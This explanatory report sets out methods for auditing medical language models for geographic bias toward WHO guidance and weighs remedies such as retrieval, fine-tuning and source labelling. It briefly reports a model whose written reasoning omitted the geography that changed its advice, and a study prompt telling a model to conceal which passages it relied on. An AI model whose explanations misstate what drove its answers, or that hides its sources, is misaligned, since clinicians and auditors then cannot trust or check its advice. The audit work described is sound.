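In a location-swap test, the auditor changes only the patient's location. Munira and Kabir (2026) did this in *Does Country Matter?* with records from a kidney disease survey in Bangladesh. They gave two small models nine facts about each person, such as age and blood pressure history, and asked whether the person had chronic kidney disease. They then replaced "Bangladesh" with each of 25 other countries.

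| Country given | Qwen3-8B: detected, of 65 with the disease | Mistral 7B: detected, of 65 with the disease | Mistral 7B: cleared, of 91 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 65 | 65 | 91 |
| India | 65 | 65 | 91 |
| Finland | 59 | 65 | 91 |
| Norway | 50 | 65 | 91 |
| Iceland | 50 | 63 | 91 |
| United Arab Emirates | 53–55 | 65 | 71 |

The changes in the models' answers did not follow real differences in how common the disease is. But Munira and Kabir used only the 156 people whom both models had classified correctly when the prompt described them as Bangladeshi. Changing the country could therefore lower the scores but never raise them, so the results cannot show that the models work better for Bangladesh than for Norway. An auditor should keep everyone in the test and add a control, such as rewording the prompt without changing the country. If rewording changes as many answers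 as changing the country does, the model is sensitive to prompt changes in general and not specifically biased about places.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites audits of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model. Models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same, so an auditor needs to know how often that happens to interpret such a figure.

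A good set of location-swap questions includes some whose answer should stay the same, such as how tuberculosis spreads, and some whose answer should change, such as the choice of malaria drug, which may differ between Marseille and Cayenne. With only the first kind, a model that ignored location would get full marks.

The auditor should not rely on the model's explanations of its advice. When Wong tested Gemini on headache symptoms, its emergency advice changed with the language and the stated location, but its written reasoning described much the same clinical picture each time and did not mention geography.

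A source-swap test keeps the patient and place fixed and changes the guidance. The auditor can give the model WHO's passage, then the local one, then both in each order, and see which advice it follows and whether it mentions the conflict. Swapping only the names on the passages tests whether the model gives WHO's name extra weight. The auditor can also compare the model's answers when it is given only a guideline's name with its answers when it is given the full text, since in the neuroradiology study the models often failed to follow a guideline when given only its name. The test measures how a model uses documents it is given, so it can trace an error to retrieval but not to training.

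### Who should score the answers

At least two clinicians who work in the place concerned should score each answer independently, using the current local guideline and without knowing which model wrote it. They should also be able to report that the guideline is wrong or that local clinics cannot follow it. Olatunji and colleagues included potential harm and local relevance in their ratings for AfriMed-QA, which is more useful than a single correctness score. Patients' opinions cannot replace clinicians' ratings, because consumers in the same project consistently preferred the models' answers to those of clinicians, which could reflect better explanations as easily as better advice. For traditional medicine, the Cultural Bias Score and TreeProbe's drift measures can add to the clinicians' ratings but not replace them.

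Auditors need to count harmful answers separately, because an average can hide them. *IyàwóBench* (2026), a test of how models assess fever in Nigerian primary care, cites a study of an AI system in 16 Kenyan clinics, which found that 7.8% of the system's recommendations were actively harmful. At that rate, an auditor who checked only 30 answers would have about a 9% chance of finding no harmful ones.

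### The missing experiment

To show that WHO text in the training data caused a bias, an auditor would need copies of one model with different further training. Four versions would be enough:

| Version | Further training |
|---|---|
| Base | None |
| WHO | Items made from WHO documents, without naming WHO |
| Local | The same number of items made from local guidelines, without naming the source |
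| Attributed WHO | The same WHO items, with WHO's name and the date kept |

The auditor would ask all four versions about several countries, mostly on subjects where WHO and the local guideline disagree. If the WHO version gives the local answer less often than the base version does, and WHO's answer more often, WHO's text is the likely cause. But any further training can change a model, so the local version serves as a check. If both trained versions move away from the advice of a country whose guidelines were in neither training set, the shift probably comes from the training process and not from WHO's text. Comparing the two WHO versions would show whether keeping the name and date makes the model more likely to state whose advice it is giving, or to defer to a local guideline.

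The training sets must match in topics, languages, question formats and length, and each version needs several training runs because chance affects the result of any one run. The supply of local guidelines will probably limit the size of the sets. MeditronFO's developers got about nine usable questions from each guideline, so 500 local guidelines would yield roughly 4,600 items, compared with the 247,599 that Yan and colleagues used. The WHO sets would have to shrink to the same size.

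Yan and colleagues' Public-Model and Qwen3-8B, the model it is based on, are both free to download, so anyone with a suitable computer can already make a first comparison. An auditor could give both models the same questions with identical prompts, then count how often each gives the local answer and how often it mentions WHO. This covers only the first two versions in the table, so it could not separate the effect of WHO's positions from the general effects of fine-tuning. The comparison needs both models because some of Public-Model's geographic bias may come from Qwen3-8B, which missed more kidney disease when the patient was Norwegian.

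### Measuring a widening gap

Suppose, hypothetically, that an auditor measures how often a model's answers match local guidelines before and after training on WHO text.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 60% | 52% | −8 points |
| Region B | 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 30 points | +10 points |

The last figure is a difference-in-differences, the change in one region minus the change in the other: (52 − 60) − (82 − 80) = −10. Even if Region A's questions were harder, that alone cannot explain why the gap widened, because they were equally hard before training.

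An overall average could hide all of this. If four-fifths of the test questions came from region B, the model would score 76% both before and after training. Auditors should therefore report each region's results separately, along with the number of questions used.

Whether the ten points mean anything depends on that number. Both versions of the model answer the same questions, so the auditor can use a paired test such as McNemar's, which ignores questions on which the two versions did equally well. Let b be the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right:

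χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With 100 questions from region A, a fall of eight percentage points could mean that 14 answers got worse and 6 got better. McNemar's test then gives (14 − 6)²/(14 + 6) = 3.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 500 questions and the same proportions, the statistic would be 16, which would very rarely occur by chance.

An uncertainty interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data. If 7 of region B's 100 answers got better and 5 got worse, the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from 1 point narrower to 21 points wider. With 500 questions per region and answers changing at the same rates, it runs from about 5 to 15 points wider. Treating the paired answers as independent would needlessly increase the margin in the smaller test from 11 points to 17.5.

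McNemar's test assumes that answers can change in both directions. Munira and Kabir used it on people whom all the models had classified correctly at the start, so no answer could change from wrong to right. Six lost detections were then enough to make a country's result significant, as happened with Finland. They also tested 25 countries. Even with a sound design, that many tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm if location has no effect.

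Repeating a question does not make up for having few questions. None of Wong's 30 runs recommended an emergency room, so the 95% interval for the true rate was 0% to 11.4%, which is reasonably precise. But that interval applies only to one patient with a headache and can't be used to estimate the rate for chest pain. Ten questions written from one guideline have a milder form of the same problem, because a model that has not learned the guideline may get all ten wrong.

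### What could mislead the auditor

A test cannot reveal a bias towards WHO if its answer key comes from WHO. GlobalHealthAtlas's test set has this flaw, so even the first comparison needs new questions with answer keys from local guidelines. Expert opinion may not be neutral either. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks building regional biases into the test.

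New test questions soon become less useful. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examined 56 medical benchmarks and found widespread risks that models had already trained on the test questions. The machine-learning paper *Position* calls this the "open benchmark paradox", since publishing a test helps other researchers but also lets developers train on it. It adds that fixed tests become outdated as guidelines change. An auditor could publish the method and some sample questions, keep the other questions private, and have local clinicians review the answer keys before each use. Online models also change, often without a new version number, so the auditor should save every answer with its date or use models that anyone can download.

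A language model used as a judge to score answers may share the bias being audited. Using judges from several companies helps only a little, since their models probably learned from much of the same text. It is safer to compare the judge's scores with those of local clinicians separately for each region, because a judge that agrees with clinicians 90% of the time overall could still be wrong about half the answers for a region that supplies a tenth of the questions.

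Country labels can also mislead: an auditor who entered "France" for a patient in Cayenne, French Guiana, might use the wrong malaria guideline. A country is a sensible unit for a health ministry's policy but a poor one for beliefs, languages or traditional medicine, which vary within borders and cross them. The auditor should record the district and type of clinic where these affect the advice, and ask patients' representatives about values instead of inferring them from nationality. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people from the communities concerned should design and govern the categories.

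Translation errors can look like geographic bias, because a model may fail a Swahili question that was badly translated. Yang and colleagues had medical experts fluent in each language check GlobMed, whereas Hisada and colleagues used machine translation without a medical check. Translating a question back into English can catch some errors, but a capable model may correct a mistake as it translates and so hide it. It is better to have a clinician who speaks the language write the case from the same clinical facts, and a second one confirm that the facts are unchanged.

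## What could reduce the skew, and at what cost?

The easiest remedy is to name the source in each item. GlobalHealthAtlas instructed its models to remove institutions' names from most items, but it could have instructed them to include the names. An item on salt would then begin "In 2013 WHO recommended", which stays true even if WHO or a national authority later recommends something else. Software can copy the issuing body and date from the archive's records, so no expert has to add them.

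*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that retrieves from 63,650 passages taken from 87 guideline documents. Each passage has a header that gives its source file and page. The header for a passage on when to withhold magnesium sulfate, for example, gives page 204 of a 2017 WHO document, so a midwife who doubts the answer can check it. By contrast, a prompt published with *Pregnant Questions* (2023), a study of maternal health questions, told the model to use only the supplied passages and not to reveal that it was doing so.

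Keeping names in the training data could lead to false attribution. Tan and colleagues found that models are already poor at naming the guideline behind a recommendation. A model that has learned to write "WHO recommends" may attach the phrase to someone else's advice, and users would probably trust that mistake more than an unattributed one. Developers would need to check attributions separately from medical accuracy.

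### Delete old guidance or label it

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 questions about recommendations that an organization had changed in its own guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose the outdated one 25% of the time. Accuracy was gradually lower for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that new advice appears less often in training text than older, widely cited advice.

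If they are right, deleting superseded guidelines should help, but only a little. A developer can remove an old WHO document from a collection but not the many journal articles that repeat it. The cost-effectiveness thresholds that WHO's economists abandoned are one example.

Labels may not be enough either. When Guan and colleagues asked models what an older guideline had recommended and gave its year, the models were only 25–54% as accurate as they were on current advice. Giving them search tools changed the results by −3% to +14%. The models had presumably seen many dated guidelines in training, so they need more consistent dating than ordinary text provides. Adding a date to every training item might work better, but that is a guess.

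Deletion also removes useful information. WHO may replace one recommendation and leave the rest of a guideline in force. A health ministry may still be using rules adapted from an earlier WHO edition, and a model trained only on the newest edition could treat those rules as errors. Models may be hardest to keep current for the regions with the least text. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models are trained on few updates from under-represented guideline regions, which may make them worse at identifying when that advice has expired.

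### Add regional and national sources

HelpMum, a Nigerian health organization, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately for maternal health and vaccination, with opposite results. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes both attempts. Both training sets included conversations from HelpMum's chatbots and WHO and UNICEF text that GPT-4o had turned into questions and answers. A Nigerian doctor compiled about 32% of the maternal set. GPT-4o produced about 89% of the vaccination set, which included national guidelines but nothing written by clinicians for the project.

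Two Nigerian doctors then rated answers to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written them.

| | Maternal, original | Maternal, fine-tuned | Vaccination, original | Vaccination, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.38 | 4.57 | 4.34 |
| Relevance to African settings (out of 5) | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
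| All critical issues | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

Most of the vaccination model's safety problems concerned keeping vaccines cold. One doctor noted that it underestimated the time limits on using a mixed vaccine during a power cut, the kind of local problem the training was supposed to address.

Ajibade and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the clinician's contribution. That is plausible, but the maternal set was also four times as large, with more than 36,000 question-answer pairs, and the two sets cover different subjects. The two doctors who rated the answers are co-authors of the study, although they rated them blind. Both sets contained WHO text, so the comparison cannot isolate WHO's influence. It does show that adding a national source does not guarantee better local advice.

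More sources also bring more disagreement. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease, in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations (35%) were consistent. A developer who added such guidelines to a training set without naming their sources would teach the model contradictory answers to the same question. Some national guidelines will also be out of date or rest on weaker evidence than WHO's. Excluding them would leave the model with only WHO's position, so it is better to include them, labelled with their date and the quality of their evidence.

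### Fine-tuning on Pakistani patient records

Patient records are another local source. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* used 200 notes from a Pakistani hospital network, which six clinicians had labelled. In one task, models had to mark every medical problem, test and treatment in a note. The researchers fine-tuned four small medical models on American notes and, separately, on the Pakistani ones. They scored them with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's marks that were right) with recall R (the share of the correct items that it found):

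F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | Tuned on US notes, tested on US notes | Tuned on US notes, tested on Pakistani notes | Tuned on Pakistani notes, tested on Pakistani notes | Tuned on Pakistani notes, tested on US notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

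Local fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance, but the resulting models did poorly on American notes. A hospital group working in several countries might therefore need several versions. Fine-tuning took only one to three hours on a single graphics processor for each model and task. The clinicians' labelling was harder, and the researchers describe it as demanding work for busy doctors.

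GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.91 on the Pakistani notes with no local training, higher than any of the specialized models. The locally tuned models did better on a second task, answering questions about the notes, but a developer should still try a good general model before paying for labels. All of these models are now old. Extracting facts from a note is also a different skill from giving advice, so the study cannot show that fine-tuning on records makes a model follow Pakistan's guidelines. A model that learned treatment from records would also learn local doctors' bad habits.

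### Sample by coverage

A developer who cannot find more regional documents can train the model on the existing ones more often. Suppose a region's institutions wrote 40 of a corpus's 1,000 documents, or 4%, and the developer wants those documents to make up 25% of the training examples. The developer would have to use each regional document eight times as often as each of the others.

Repetition on that scale could make the model memorize those 40 documents, including their errors. A gentler rule, common in training multilingual models, raises each group's document count n to a power α between 0 and 1:

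Share of group i = nᵢ^α / Σ nⱼ^α

With α = 0.5, the region's share would rise from 4% to about 17%, and the model would train on each regional document about five times as often as on each of the others. Yan and colleagues propose sampling by coverage for GlobalHealthAtlas but did not test it. This sampling also can't supply missing advice. If all 40 documents are about HIV, the model will still have nothing on the region's approach to diabetes. Translation has the same limitation. GlobMed, for example, improved scores in African languages without adding African guidelines.

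### Retrieve the local guideline

Giving the model the right document when it answers has the strongest measured effects. Attaching the full text fixed most of the errors in the neuroradiology study, and a larger experiment supports this approach. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) wrote 731 cases on which the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, differ. Web search improved Gemini models' adherence to the international advice by 4.2 percentage points and to newly updated American advice by 4.6 points, but adherence was still much lower than when the models were given the target guideline itself. Condensed excerpts worked better than whole chapters.

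That "international" edition draws mainly on the United States, Britain, Europe, Oceania and other major producers of guidelines, so the gain may not carry over to a country whose guidelines are hard to find online. The researchers work mostly at Google, tested Google's models and used another Gemini model as the judge, although they calibrated it against doctors' ratings.

Retrieval is easiest where one body's guidelines cover most of a health system. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system for searching the guidelines of NICE, which issues national guidance in England. According to *MDIA* (2026), a NICE-based system was 99.5% faithful to its sources and reduced unsafe responses by 67%. A clinic in Lagos that used such a system would get faithful summaries of guidance written for England. *Clean & Clear* (2025) describes a chatbot that points doctors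 to passages in one London hospital's guidelines and does little interpreting. This limits the influence of the model's defaults but leaves more of the interpretation to the doctor.

Suitable local documents were scarce for MAM-AI, so most of its clinical guidance comes from WHO, NICE and other outside bodies. Its Zanzibari and Tanzanian sources cover midwives' scope of practice, training and service standards. Retrieval did not improve the small model's answers on average, but Ren found that answers were specific when the document store held the right passage and vague otherwise. These results come from benchmarks, and no midwife has yet used the system in the field.

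Retrieving only local guidance could also remove a shared minimum safety standard. A national document might be old or omit a warning that WHO gives, and Bergamaschi and colleagues note that models sometimes rely too heavily on flawed text in the prompt. A developer could always retrieve a short list of serious warnings alongside the local guideline. But conflicting passages can mislead even strong models, so the prompt would need instructions for handling disagreements between the two.

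### Ask where the patient is

A system must determine which guideline applies before it can retrieve the right one. Wong's headache experiment suggested that guessing the country from the user's language is unreliable. Asking the user is more accurate, but it takes time and requires them to give up some privacy. The system could limit both drawbacks by asking only when the relevant guidelines differ.

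A patient's location can make the model's answer worse if the model treats it as a description of the person. When Wong placed an English-speaking patient in Mumbai, the model stopped recommending an emergency room altogether, and developers should not assume the change was an improvement. Location should determine which guideline, drugs and clinics the model considers, but it is a poor basis for guessing what patients believe, what they can afford or whether they would prefer herbal remedies.

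### PROMPTS and the people who check answers

Kenya's PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, partly avoids the location problem because women enrol through public clinics. It works on basic phones and handles messages in English, Swahili and Sheng, a mixture of the two. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service receives 15,000 questions a day. Jacaranda Health, the nonprofit that runs it, has built separate versions for parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania. Its technology director, Jay Patel, told NPR that anyone who answered a nutrition question in Kenya with the answer meant for Nigeria would be ridiculed.

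According to its operator, the service follows Kenya's guidelines. Jacaranda Health's *PROMPTS* describes the routine messages as "aligned with national health guidelines", but names no document or edition. It describes the AI that answers questions as trained on millions of real conversations with mothers, but gives no figure for how often those answers match the guidelines.

The system flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent, roughly 1,050 a day, and sends them straight to a nurse. A team of 18 nurses works around the clock, answering questions and auditing automated replies. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, a randomized trial, puts the automated share at roughly 86%. At today's volume that would be 12,900 replies a day, or more than 700 for each nurse, so the nurses can almost certainly audit only a sample. An urgent message that the system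 mistakes for a routine one could go unnoticed.

Human review also costs money. The Rockefeller Foundation, which has funded the service, put the cost at 74 cents per mother when the service received 10,000–12,000 questions a day and AI answered about 70% of them. That is cheap for a health service, but it depends on the availability of trained nurses and of clinics that can take referrals.

Local experts can also help before a service starts. For *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant in India, clinicians and public health experts from partner organizations helped set the requirements and grading criteria and assess the answers. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing triage chatbots, includes a Kenyan rubric that covers the user's condition, stage of life, and practical and geographic circumstances. A language model applies the rubric, which saves clinicians' time but brings back the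 risk of biased grading.

Human graders have biases too. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators seemed to favour the models' long, structured answers over clinicians' brief ones. The team had collected more than 5,000 real questions from community health workers in Rwanda, who may well need the brief answer. For traditional medicine, one grader should be a practitioner who can tell whether the description is right, and another should be able to judge whether the advice is safe.

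### What WHO asks of developers

*Global health and big data* (Goodman, Reis and colleagues, 2023) traces WHO's advice on AI in health to a 2017 meeting on ethics, big data and AI. In January 2024 WHO published 40 recommendations on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce more than one type of data. *Tackling Bias, Inequality, Lack of Privacy* (Stawiska, 2024) reports that WHO wants developers to involve everyone affected from the design stage, to be transparent, and to let people raise concerns. WHO also wants governments to audit the models and enforce accuracy standards. Asking local clinicians to help design and grade a system would fit this advice.

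WHO's September 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence-related health research: ethics review and oversight*, instead addresses researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers. It aims to make this research responsible and beneficial to everyone. It would affect a company mainly when the company studies patients or needs approval or funding to do so.

Stawiska's account of the 2024 guidance discusses biased data in general, and WHO's summary of the 2026 report calls for responsible research. Neither mentions a skew in WHO's own publications, but both are short, and the full documents may discuss it. The 2023 editorial by WHO staff did not single out WHO's texts either.

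WHO writes documents that developers train on and also advises those developers about bias. It runs the Global Initiative on AI for Health with two other UN agencies, and the initiative met in Hangzhou in September 2026 to work on governance standards, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 897* (2026). If WHO considers its advice well founded, it may not see a model's agreement with that advice as bias. Someone outside WHO should therefore carry out any audit of its influence.

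WHO is also better placed than anyone to reduce the problem in the documents themselves. It could publish every recommendation with a machine-readable record of its date, its strength, the certainty of the evidence and whether a later recommendation has replaced it. Developers would then not have to work these out from a PDF. Links to countries' adapted versions would help even more, but ministries would have to report their changes and WHO would have to keep the links current.

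### Who should decide when guidelines conflict?

None of these remedies settles whose advice a model should follow. The case for following WHO is strongest when the dispute is about evidence, because WHO can assemble reviews that many health ministries cannot afford. A common standard also protects patients from a government that changes policy without good evidence, as the United States did on hepatitis B vaccination.

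A health ministry has a better claim when its disagreement with WHO comes from local facts, such as drug resistance or what pharmacies stock. It is also answerable to the people affected. In South Africa, the National Essential Medicines List Committee, which the health minister appointed, invites comments on draft advice for asthma and tuberculosis in its *Notice of Request for Comment on the Standard Treatment Guidelines* (2026). WHO's guideline groups are much harder for a South African patient to reach. The question is part of a wider argument about power in global health. International Health Policies highlights a *Lancet* comment by Ebere Okereke and colleagues, who want talk of national sovereignty to become real power for countries. A model that always favoured WHO over ministries would work against that aim, though a model that always followed ministries would repeat their mistakes.

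Clinicians know things that neither body can, such as a patient's other illnesses, but they also miss things. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care doctors followed the reference guidance in 50.5% of cases on their own and in 70.0% with AI recommendations. The study measured agreement with a guideline, not patients' health, so some of the departures may have been sensible. If a model gives doctors the guideline and the reasons behind it, they can still depart from it knowingly.

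A patient's claim to decide is strongest when the choice depends on values. WHO accepted this in 2025 when it gave mothers with HIV more say over breastfeeding. But a patient cannot choose a drug that no local pharmacy stocks, and refusing treatment for tuberculosis puts other people at risk.

A sensible default would be to give the local recommendation first, then mention WHO's if it differs in a way that matters, with the date and the reason for each. The model should put WHO's advice first when the local guideline is clearly dangerous or long out of date. A named panel that includes local clinicians and patients should decide what counts as clearly dangerous, since otherwise the developer will decide without telling anyone. The panel also has to settle conflicts for emergencies in advance, because there may be no time to explain a disagreement. A midwife treating a woman who is bleeding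 heavily needs one set of instructions for the drugs she has.
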